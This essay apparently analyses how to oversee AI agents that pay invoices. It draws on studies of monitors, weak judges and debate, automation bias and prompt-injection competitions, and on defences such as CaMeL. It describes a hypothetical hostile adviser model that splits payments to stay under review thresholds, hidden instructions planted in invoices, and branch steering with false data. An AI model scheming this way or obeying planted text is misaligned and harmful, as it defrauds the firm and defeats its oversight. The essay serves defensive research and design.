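Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compared the reviewer with people. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one of their permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in a test environment and may have taken less care than they would with their own code, but ordinary users also approve 97% of single requests. Those users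 reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so people may be better monitors when they can see several steps at once.

Injected actions have a different cause, prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 such attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the monitor's effect, because the agents themselves resisted nearly all the attacks even with the safeguards switched off, when only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show more clearly what a monitor can add. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, a reduction of about 69%. The software developer Willison (2026) welcomed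 Anthropic's result but wanted more independent confirmation.

### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a monitor that developers would trust because it is non-agentic, rather than because it is weak. This "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own and would only explain observations and answer questions with probabilities. Used as a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action leads to harm, and the system would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold.

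This design has an advantage over a reviewer that looks for suspicious features because it estimates consequences. In principle, its estimate would include harm that appears many steps later. It would also account for uncertainty. If several explanations fit the evidence and one implies that a payment goes to a thief, the estimate should rise even if that explanation is not the most likely.

The threshold would have to be very low when the possible harm is very large, and estimates that low are hard to check. By the 3/n rule, it would take about three million harmless trials to confirm that a class of actions has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster.

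The main objection is that the predictor would need to understand the world about as well as the agent it guards. To foresee the results of a capable agent's action, it has to anticipate the agent's later steps and how other people will respond. A small model could make such estimates, but they would be poor for exactly the plans that the firm cannot evaluate itself. A predictor good enough for the job would no longer be too weak to scheme, so developers would have to show that it had no goals. Balesni and colleagues considered evidence about a model's goals too immature to base a safety argument on.

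## Small planners that depend on stronger advisers

A planner can make up for the understanding it lacks by asking a stronger adviser. But if it always follows the advice, the adviser is in effect making the decisions, even though its authority score is still 0.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

Economists have studied the same problem in companies. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. A manager with the right to overrule a subordinate may not use it, because the subordinate knows more and the manager might choose something worse.

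Their model has a principal, who is in charge, and an agent, who investigates and makes recommendations. In version B, the principal is the small planner and the agent is the adviser. They can carry out one of several projects or none. At first all the projects look alike, and some are bad enough that neither party would choose at random. Each party then tries to find out what the projects are worth. A planner that succeeds picks the project it likes best. If only the adviser succeeds, it recommends its own favourite and the planner accepts. If both fail, nothing happens. The planner's expected payoff is:

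E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

B is the value to the planner of its best project. E is the probability that the planner learns the projects' values itself, and e is the probability that the adviser does. α (alpha) is the fraction of B that the planner can expect from the adviser's favourite project, so it measures how well their interests agree. The last term, g(E), is the amount that the planner's effort to learn the values subtracts from its payoff.

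Aghion and Tirole assume that α is greater than 0 and at most 1, so an uninformed planner gains, on average, by accepting the recommendation. It therefore accepts, and the adviser in effect decides with probability (1 − E)e.

### An adviser that decides 72% of the time

Suppose the planner understands 20% of the difficult invoices by itself and the adviser understands 90% of them, so E is 0.2 and e is 0.9. The planner has the formal right to decide on all of these invoices, but it decides on its own knowledge for 20% of them. The adviser in effect decides another 72% (0.8 × 0.9). Neither understands the remaining 8%, and the firm does nothing about those.

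If B is 100 and α is 0.8, the payoff before effort costs is:

0.2 × 100 + 0.72 × 0.8 × 100 = 20 + 57.6 = 77.6

The planner would get only 20 without the adviser, so the advice nearly quadruples its payoff. If the adviser is instead hostile and recommends payments that lose as much as the best choice would have gained, α is −1, which is outside the paper's assumptions, and the payoff falls to 20 − 72, or −52. A planner that refused all advice it could not check would get 20 whether the adviser was helpful or hostile.

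The adviser is both useful and dangerous because it settles the 72% of cases that the planner doesn't understand. Refusing its advice loses 57.6 if the adviser is honest and saves 72 if it is hostile, so accepting is better as long as the chance of hostility is below 44%. This threshold assumes that a bad decision does no more harm than a good one does good. If the hostile adviser could do 100 times as much damage, the threshold would fall to about 0.8%.

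A hostile adviser could also give correct advice on the first thousand contracts before giving wrong advice on the one worth stealing from. Until then, its record would look the same as an honest adviser's.

### Why a good adviser gets less scrutiny

The planner can raise E by working harder to understand the invoices itself. In the model, each unit of E that it adds is worth (1 − αe)·B. Raising E by ten percentage points gains the planner 6 with an adviser that understands half the invoices, but only 2.8 with the adviser that understands 90%. So the planner has less reason to learn for itself as the adviser improves.

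If the adviser is hostile, the same ten points are worth 19, because the adviser can't corrupt any case the planner understands. But a planner that believes α is 0.8 will put in the effort that suits that value. It therefore checks least when the adviser is very capable and secretly hostile, which is when checking would help most.

Heavy workloads and time pressure, both ordinary working conditions, make this worse. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, and that a superior under time pressure investigates a proposal only superficially before approving it. A small model with 10,000 invoices to pay by Friday has both problems.

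The adviser may also benefit from keeping the planner ignorant. In one extension of the model, the agent has background information that would make the principal's investigation easier. The agent gains by sharing it only if β is greater than e, where β is the fraction of its own benefit that it still gets when the principal's favourite is chosen. An adviser that understands 90% of the invoices (e = 0.9) would keep the background to itself even if β were 0.8. An adviser could therefore have aims quite close to the firm's and still prefer to give answers without the background that would help the planner check them.

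Aghion and Tirole were describing people in organisations, and a language model may not weigh its interests in this way. Their theory also overstates the planner's reliability, because it assumes that a planner that knows the right answer will stick to it, and weak language models often abandon right answers.

### Weak judges and strong advocates

Researchers have tested how well weak models judge the arguments of stronger ones. In a setup called consultancy, one strong model argues for an answer and a weaker judge decides whether to accept it. In debate, two strong models argue for opposing answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy. A small planner with a single adviser is in that position too.

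*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) provided early evidence in favour of advisers. People who answered difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chat model did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did without help, so they must have rejected at least some of its mistakes.

Weak models were much worse at judging a stronger model's advice. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used Gemini 1.5 Pro as a consultant to weaker judges on nine tasks, including reading, maths and science questions. In one version, the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which was right for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. The judges were equally convinced whether it was right or wrong. When they watched a debate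 instead, they were much better at noticing wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did no better on the reading tasks with a debate than when it guessed without seeing the article, and on questions with no article it did worse with a debate than when it answered alone. Every judge did best on the reading tasks when it could read the article itself, which is a good reason to give the small planner the contract as well as the adviser's account of it.

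A more skilled adviser can make a weak judge less accurate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that judges' accuracy fell as consultants became more skilled and rose as debaters did. Selecting for persuasiveness improved consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assessed claims about Covid and the climate. A single consultant helped them when it was right and sharply reduced their accuracy when it was wrong. As a judge, GPT-4o did better with a strong consultant than with a weak one, while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B was swayed equally by both.

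Results with newer models are mixed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose a solution and defend it to a weaker judge. In the debate version, a critic based on the same strong model also examined the solution and could agree or disagree with it. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The table shows how many problems each model solved alone and how much the critic improved the judge's verdicts, in points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

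| Strong model | Judge | Task | Strong model alone | Judge alone | Gain from critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

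The range for the first pair comes from two different prompts, and the last two results could be due to chance. Where the critic helped, it was mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues found that this happened only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. The two judges that gained nothing checked less when they had a critic. In a sample of its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had checked the solution 67% to 82% of the time without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead.

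The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. But the judges that benefited include Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which few developers would call too weak to scheme. The 4-billion-parameter model, the most likely candidate for a trusted planner, was one of the two that gained nothing.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for small models. Judges chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. They started below chance because the researchers had deliberately included many who held a mistaken general belief about the topic.

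None of the three small open models improved significantly, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Guessing would score 50%, so the debate removed any advantage the model had from its own knowledge. The larger, more capable judges didn't reliably avoid a drop either. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although chance could explain that fall.

In the invoice calculation, the planner was safe in the 20% of cases it understood. A planner like Gemma-3-4B might fail in some of those cases too, and a hostile adviser would then succeed more often than the calculated 72%.

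### Advice that is hard to check

People also rely too much on machines' advice, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies in which people could do the task by hand and check the machine's advice. They found the bias even in people doing a single task, although it was usually thought to appear only when people do several tasks at once. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the advice was complicated to verify.

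This fits the difference between the two jobs fairly well. A planner that works out what a contract requires is doing something like diagnosis, while a reviewer that checks a payment against a record is closer to monitoring. The evidence is limited, though, because all of the studies were about people, and few reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group.

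In experiments on electronic prescribing, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people did less to verify that a prescription was safe when software advised them. When the software was wrong, those who checked less made more errors. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that more complex tasks did not lead to more of these errors, so the link between task difficulty and such errors is not settled. The same study found that correct warnings greatly reduced prescribing errors, so a clinic that switched off the software to prevent over-reliance could easily do more harm than good.

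*Confirmation bias* (2025) connects this research with the experiments on models by treating consultancy as a situation that can produce automation bias. The drop in checking by gpt-oss-20B looks similar to the drop among prescribers, though the causes may be quite different. A prescriber saves effort by trusting the software, while a small model may have learned in training that expert-sounding text is usually right.

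### Evidence the planner can check

The planner regains some control if the adviser has to prove what it claims. Aghion and Tirole call information hard if the other party can verify it immediately and at no cost, and soft if they can only take it as a suggestion. In their example, one of the relevant projects would lose the principal (here, the planner) money, but the principal doesn't know which. If information is hard, the principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent (the adviser) proves that its proposal isn't the losing one. The agent still chooses among the harmless projects, but it can no longer get the harmful one approved.

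For an invoice, the adviser might have to quote the clause that makes the payment due, and ordinary software could confirm that the clause is in the contract and names the same payee. Suppose an honest adviser can supply such proof for 60% of its recommendations, while 5% of a hostile adviser's harmful recommendations also pass the check. These figures are invented. With the same values as before, the planner's payoffs are:

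| Planner's rule | Honest adviser | Hostile adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all advice | 77.6 | −52 |
| Accept only advice with proof | 54.6 | 16.4 |
| Refuse all unchecked advice | 20 | 20 |

Requiring proof gives up 23 points if the adviser is honest and avoids most of the loss if it is hostile. As before, whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage the adviser could do. If a harmful payment costs 100 times what a good decision gains, requiring proof is the best of the three rules when the chance of hostility is between about 0.3% and 9%. A firm that takes scheming seriously but still uses the model probably puts the chance in that range.

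An accurate proof can still mislead if it quotes a genuine clause but leaves out another that cancels it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that in earlier experiments, human judges in consultancy often went wrong because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. The check therefore has to cover what the adviser omitted, which may again require someone who understands the contract.

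### More advisers and narrower questions

A firm could ask two advisers and act only when they agree. If each has a 10% chance of being hostile, and these chances are independent, the chance that both are hostile is 1%. But two copies of the same model are probably either both hostile or both honest, so the chance that both are hostile stays close to 10%.

Even honest advisers add little if they all do the same job. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a second consultant instead of a critic, and this did not close the gap. The second consultant added more advocacy but checked nothing. A single critique produced nearly all the benefit of a debate, and further rounds made no difference. A planner is therefore better served by one adviser that answers and another, preferably from a different developer, that looks for mistakes in the answer. This helps only if the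 planner checks the criticism, and the experiments suggest that small models often won't.

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven did not improve its final accuracy. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but it did not help panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In three-member panels of copies, the only judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with a wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. These results are only indirect evidence about advisers, since the panels were made up of judges, but they give the firm a reason to collect each model's answer separately and not let the models persuade each other.

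Narrow questions make it easier for the planner to check each answer. A planner that asks "Should we pay this invoice?" leaves the whole decision to the adviser, but it keeps most of the decision if it asks "Does clause 9 limit the monthly fee?" *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a similar approach, in which two strong models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing for opposite sides. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average and slightly worsened those of the stronger judges. The comparison used only one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The weak judge also has to verify an agreement between the strong models, so two hostile advisers working together might find this method easier to exploit than debate.

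Asking narrow questions also takes skill, because the planner has to know that clause 9 matters before it can ask about it. If it asks the adviser which clauses are important, the adviser controls what the planner looks at and can mislead it without giving a false answer.

### Whether a weak model stays weak

The firm ran the weakness tests on its small planner without an adviser, but in version B the planner can consult a stronger model that would pass them.

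Capability tests often miss what a model could do with scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. One argument for the weakness tests is that scheming is an exception. On this view, a model has to plan its deception silently, in the single pass of computation that produces each token, because people could read any plan it wrote down. Scaffolding doesn't improve what a model can do in a single pass, so it would not undermine the tests.

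The objection is that a model trained by reinforcement learning could spread its planning over many passes, doing a small part in each. The argument then holds only if people can read any notes the model keeps. If it has a hidden scratchpad, developers face their usual problem that extra tools may supply an ability the test missed.

The planner's questions and the strong adviser's answers are ordinary text that the firm can store and read, so the adviser isn't exactly a hidden scratchpad. But the adviser thinks before it answers and gives the planner only the result, and it is capable enough that nobody can rule out silent planning.

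Suppose first that the planner has an aim of its own but is too weak to plan for it, so it has to ask an adviser for help. If it asked how to hide a payment from the auditors, the question would stand out in the record, and an honest adviser would presumably refuse to answer. A model too weak to plan a deception may also be too weak to disguise such a question. The argument from weakness is fairly strong here, though a question about which payments the staff usually check could pass as routine.

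The case for trusting a weak planner holds up much less well if the adviser has the hidden aim. The adviser might recommend splitting large payments to reduce bank fees, which also keeps each one below the amount that staff review. A week later it might recommend new bank details for a supplier. The planner follows both recommendations in good faith and hides nothing, so it is still not scheming. But the planner and adviser together now meet the three conditions in the definition of scheming, because their combined behavior is misaligned, covert and strategic. The planner's weakness therefore no longer protects the firm, even though the tests measured it correctly.

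Giving the two models the same quiz together would not help, because the planner could forward every question and the score would measure the adviser. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025), combinations of models did harm that neither model could do alone. The firm would learn more by replacing the adviser with a strong model instructed to mislead and counting the harmful payments the planner makes. As with the reviewer's detection rate, the result would apply only to attackers about as good as the one in the test.

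Version B still has an advantage over giving the strong model tools. A hostile adviser can't act until the planner asks, and it may not learn whether the planner followed its last answer. These limits make a multi-step plan harder to carry out. How much harder depends on how often the planner asks, and the untrained Qwen3-8B asked most of the time.

### Showing a monitor only the action

In version A, the strong agent's explanation can mislead the reviewer, just as a consultant can mislead a weak judge. But the firm can withhold the explanation and show the reviewer only the proposed payment, the contract and the delivery record, much as Anthropic hides the coding agent's explanations from the reviewer in auto mode.

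In some of Elasky and colleagues' tests, the judge saw only the problem and the proposed solution. On the logic puzzles, adding the proposer's explanation helped judges recognise correct solutions but also made them accept more wrong ones. This suggests that a reviewer who sees no explanations would miss fewer bad payments but hold up more good ones. The firm would probably accept that trade-off, since a bad payment costs it $20,000 and a false alarm costs $50.

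The same protection doesn't work for the planner. The planner consults the adviser because it doesn't understand the contract, so without the advice it can decide only the 20% of cases it understands by itself. The firm could pass on the adviser's recommendation without the reasoning, but the planner would then have even less to check.

Aghion and Tirole draw a related distinction between their own model and economic models of monitoring. In a monitoring model, both sides know in advance what would be wrong, such as cheating on taxes or stealing from the company, and more checking always makes the agent behave better. In their own model, nobody knows at the start which project is best, so the person in charge depends on what the agent reports. Much of the reviewer's work fits the monitoring model, because a payment to the wrong account is wrong however well the agent explains it. The reviewer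 has this advantage only while it can understand the evidence by itself. If it needed a stronger model to interpret the contract, it would depend on an adviser just as the planner does.

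## Manipulation through documents, messages and negotiation

Besides what its advisers tell it, the small model reads invoices, contracts and emails, all of which come from people outside the firm. Some of the senders want money they aren't owed, and they can get it by misleading even an honest model if it can spend the firm's money.

The best-known method is prompt injection, the planting of instructions in a document. In his December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a command into a web form and the database behind the form runs it. Programmers can stop that attack by sending commands and data to the database separately. But a language model receives the firm's instructions and the supplier's invoice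 as one run of text and predicts the next token, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its permissions by someone who has fewer. A dishonest supplier can't log in to the firm's bank, but the planner in version B can pay from the account, so the supplier only has to trick the planner into paying. David C advises developers to assume that a successful attacker can do whatever the model's tools allow. The possible damage therefore depends on what the model is authorized to do, which differs greatly between the two versions.

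### One planted instruction in both versions

Suppose a genuine invoice for $400 contains a hidden line of text meant for any AI that reads it. In version B, the planner opens the invoice to decide what to pay. If it mistakes the line for an instruction from the firm, it may choose a different action, such as changing another supplier's bank details or paying an invoice that doesn't exist, and the harm can be much larger than $400.

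In version A, the same line can change the reviewer's verdict from no to yes. This helps the attacker only if the strong agent has also proposed a harmful payment. If the agent has proposed paying the $400 that the firm owes, yes is already the right answer. David C's own example is also an attack on a reviewer, in which a job applicant hides text in a CV to make a recruiter's model approve it. The model can only score the CV, but the attack still works because the applicant only wants a good score.

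The two failures in version A are not independent, though, because the agent also reads the invoice. One document could lead the agent to propose a payment and the reviewer to approve it. The attacker could also send a forgery good enough to fool an honest agent, with a hidden line telling the reviewer to approve it. The detection rate the firm measured on ordinary mistakes would then be far too high an estimate for these attacks.

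An outsider can also choose which errors an honest planner makes, and the weakness tests don't cover this because they examined only the model.

### Two public competitions

The largest measurements come from competitions in which the public attacked AI agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports one that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with the UK's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of 44 simulated jobs, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Attempts typed directly to the agent succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 27.1% for those planted as text in material the agent read. The rate for planted text was 36.8% when the attacker wanted the agent to take a forbidden action.

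Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report a second competition, which used only planted text. It tested 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

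The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped analyse the data, stressed in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that participants found at least one successful attack on every model. Even Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

The fall from 27.1% to 3.2% doesn't show how much agents improved, because the second competition used different scenarios and also required concealment. It favoured attackers in one respect, since they could see the agent's conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a supplier would have to guess how the firm's system works. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

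### Whether smaller models are easier to hijack

If small models were much easier to hijack, this would count heavily against version B, but the evidence is mixed. Dziemian and colleagues tested three sizes of Claude. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and other sources and found about 15,400 planted instructions. They then asked 13 models to summarise 100 of the affected pages, each in four formats. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, includes results for several OpenAI models. The table shows how often each model, or group of models, followed the planted text.

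| Source | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5: 1.3% | Sonnet 4.5: 1.0%; Opus 4.5: 0.5% |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Small open models: 4.2% | Medium: 0.6%; large: 1.2%; closed: 0.6% |
| *INFUSE* | GPT-5-Nano: 8.4% | GPT-5: 26.3% |

The Claude results fit the idea that smaller models are more vulnerable, but Haiku could reason before answering and the other two could not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Across all 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.31) between vulnerability and scores on a science test, and chance could explain it. They concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. The 2025 competition results also showed little connection between vulnerability and size. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o but was not correspondingly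 harder to attack.

The small models that Khodayari and colleagues tested followed the planted instruction most often when the page came as plain text, at 8.0% of the time. The small models pointed out the attack in only 4.8% of runs, compared with 25.1% for the closed models. In six runs, a model identified the planted instruction and followed it anyway. The task was only to write a summary, so the rates don't show how often an agent would do something harmful.

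The low figure for GPT-5-Nano is harder to interpret. A weak model may fall for an attack and then fail to carry it out, which would look like resistance in the results. Something similar happened to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *INFUSE*, where its low rate of 3.2% came from runs that a spending limit had cut short.

A firm therefore can't infer much about this risk from a model's size, and it can't infer anything from the model being too weak to scheme. It would have to attack its own model and count how many attacks succeed. It could also train a small model to resist, since training seems to matter so much. The newest Claude models resisted nearly every attack in the tests Anthropic commissioned for auto mode, but they are far from the weakest models available.

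Even a low success rate is a problem if the attacker can keep trying. At Haiku's rate of 1.3%, a supplier who sent 100 doctored invoices would have a 73% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. At Opus's rate, the chance would be 39%.

### When one text fools two models

In version A the attacker has to get past two models, which would be very difficult if their failures were independent. An attack that works on the strong agent 0.5% of the time and on the small reviewer 1.3% of the time would then work on both about once in 15,000 attempts.

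Dziemian and colleagues found that an attack's success on one model is far from independent of its success on others. When they reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, those that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3-VL-235B, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus.

If the same applied to the invoice firm, a text that fooled its strong agent would also fool its small reviewer at least 44% of the time. The combined success rate would then be between one in 450 and one in 250, much higher than one in 15,000 but lower than the one in 77 for a small planner working alone. Most of the protection would come from the strong agent's resistance. The estimate is rough because the competition tested agents that act, not reviewers that give verdicts, and a text that tricks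 an agent into paying may not trick a reviewer into approving.

### Attackers who learn from their results

A determined supplier would change its text between attempts rather than send the same one 100 times. CAISI advises testers to design attacks for the particular system, because real attackers will look for its weaknesses once it has stopped the known attacks.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, automated this. Their software tries a planted text on an agent, checks only whether it worked, and has a language model write a better one, without access to the agent's internal workings or defences. They tested ten defences on five models and found that fixed sets of attacks often made the defences look much better than they were. A filter called PIGuard blocked every attack in the fixed set when it protected GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks got through.

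The supplier in the invoice example could get the same feedback by counting the payments that arrive. Failed attempts might go unnoticed on both sides unless the firm records refused or unusual tool calls. David C recommends keeping this record because attackers usually need practice.

Ma and colleagues also found that an attack's chance of success depends on how much the user's request leaves open. They compared requests that specify the action and all its details, requests that specify only the action, and requests that leave even the action to be found in the documents, and the last kind was by far the most vulnerable. "Pay Acme $400 into the account on file" leaves an attacker little to change, while "deal with whatever these suppliers are asking for" leaves almost everything. Firms use a planner so that they can give vague requests like the second, so version B is most vulnerable on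 the requests for which it is most useful. The strong agent in version A may receive equally vague requests, but the firm can always ask the reviewer the same narrow question.

### Keeping the planner away from the documents

If a model can't reliably tell instructions from data, one solution is to stop the planner from reading the data. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two language models. The privileged model takes requests from the user and can use tools, but never sees text from outside. The quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes information between them.

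To pay an invoice, the privileged model asks the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the text under a label, such as VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the label. The privileged model then asks for the account number and the amount in VAR1. The controller passes the invoice to the quarantined model and stores the two answers as VAR2 and VAR3. The privileged model orders a payment of VAR3 to VAR2, and the controller fills in the values. Only the quarantined model has read the planted instruction, and it can't make payments.

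As an exception, Willison lets the privileged model see an answer if the controller can confirm that it comes from a fixed list, such as "invoice", "reminder" or "other", because an attacker can't hide an instruction in one of those words. He called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

In version B, the small planner would be the privileged model. But if its adviser has read a doctored contract, the adviser may repeat the planted text in its answer. Willison warned that this danger arises whenever one model's output becomes another's input. To stay protected, the planner would have to give up reading the adviser's explanations of the contract, which are the help it needs most.

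### From two models to CaMeL

Even with this pattern, the planted text can still make the quarantined model return the wrong account number, although it can't make the privileged model choose a new action. The privileged model then orders the intended payment to the wrong person without ever receiving the number.

Google DeepMind designed CaMeL (2025) to close this gap, and Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how it works. The privileged model first turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It writes this program before any document is opened, so nothing in the documents can change the steps. A special interpreter then runs the program one step at a time and calls the quarantined model when it needs a value from a document.

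The interpreter also records where each value came from. If the account number came from the invoice, the interpreter marks it as untrusted, along with anything computed from it. Before each tool call, it checks these marks against the firm's rules. One rule might allow payments only to account numbers from the firm's own supplier file. If the number came from the invoice, the interpreter refuses the payment or asks a person.

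Willison prefers this protection to filters that use more AI because it relies on software that applies fixed rules. If a filter catches 99% of attacks, an attacker can still look for the 1% it misses. But somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and users who are asked for permission too often will learn to agree to everything.

The design also suggests using the small model to read values out of documents. Willison quotes the DeepMind researchers' view that this is probably easier than writing the plan, so a smaller model could do it. Version B instead uses the weak model as the planner. Planning every step before seeing any results takes more skill than reacting to results, and earlier experiments found that small models were already weak at long tasks with tools.

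### False data inside a permitted action

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between fixing which actions the system takes, in what order and under what conditions, and protecting the data inside those actions. Separating the planner from the documents provides only the first kind of protection.

Suppose the planner writes a program that pays an invoice if the delivery record confirms the goods arrived, and otherwise holds it. A forger can trigger the payment without changing the program by making the quarantined model report that the goods arrived. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and showed that it works on agents that operate a computer through its screen.

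*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) compared planted instructions with planted data, using a GPT-5.2 agent in simulated workplaces, including a bank. Without extra defences, the agent followed 0.2% of 935 planted instructions from an existing collection, but false data that passed for genuine records succeeded in 49.1% of 108 attacks. The two-model design alone reduced this only to 25.0%, because the quarantined model still extracted wrong values. The table compares the unprotected agent with three defences for which the paper also reports the share of ordinary tasks completed.

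| Defence | False-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Unpredictable labels on data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules limiting the agent's actions | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

With strict tracking, the interpreter also marks an action as influenced by a document if the document affected the decision to take it. This stops branch steering but flags much legitimate work, because most payments depend on something in an invoice. A less strict version of CaMeL let 23.1% of the attacks through. The researchers traced this to a software fault that lost the marks when the quarantined model extracted a value.

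*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL and found that its rules blocked every attack, but that the number of completed tasks again fell sharply. With the rules switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. The same paper reports that another design, Randori, was almost as secure as CaMeL and completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent, so the approach may not inherently reduce task completion. An earlier survey, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), had described CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of undefended systems.

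One drawback of CaMeL is that its planner has to write code to process a tool's answer before it has seen one, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out. An ordinary agent can look at the answer and adapt, but CaMeL's planner needs a precise description in advance of what each tool returns. Developers can write these descriptions once for each set of tools.

On screen-based work, the planner has to prepare for far more possibilities. In tests by Foerster and colleagues, the average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches in the simpler workplace simulation. Their system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

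Paying invoices probably suits CaMeL better than most of these tasks, because the steps hardly vary and the firm already has a list of its suppliers' accounts. A fixed program with a rule about payees could handle routine invoices. The planner's judgement would matter mostly for disputed or unusual ones, which are the hardest to plan for without reading them.

### Monitors have to read what they judge

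The firm can't protect the reviewer in version A in the same way, because the reviewer has to read the invoice to check whether the payment matches it. The job can still be divided. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a monitor in which one role reads the suspicious material and another gives the verdict. But if the text deceives the first role, the second will base its verdict on a false report.

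The reviewer needs this protection less because it can answer only yes or no, which is as restricted as the fixed lists that Willison allows the privileged model to see.

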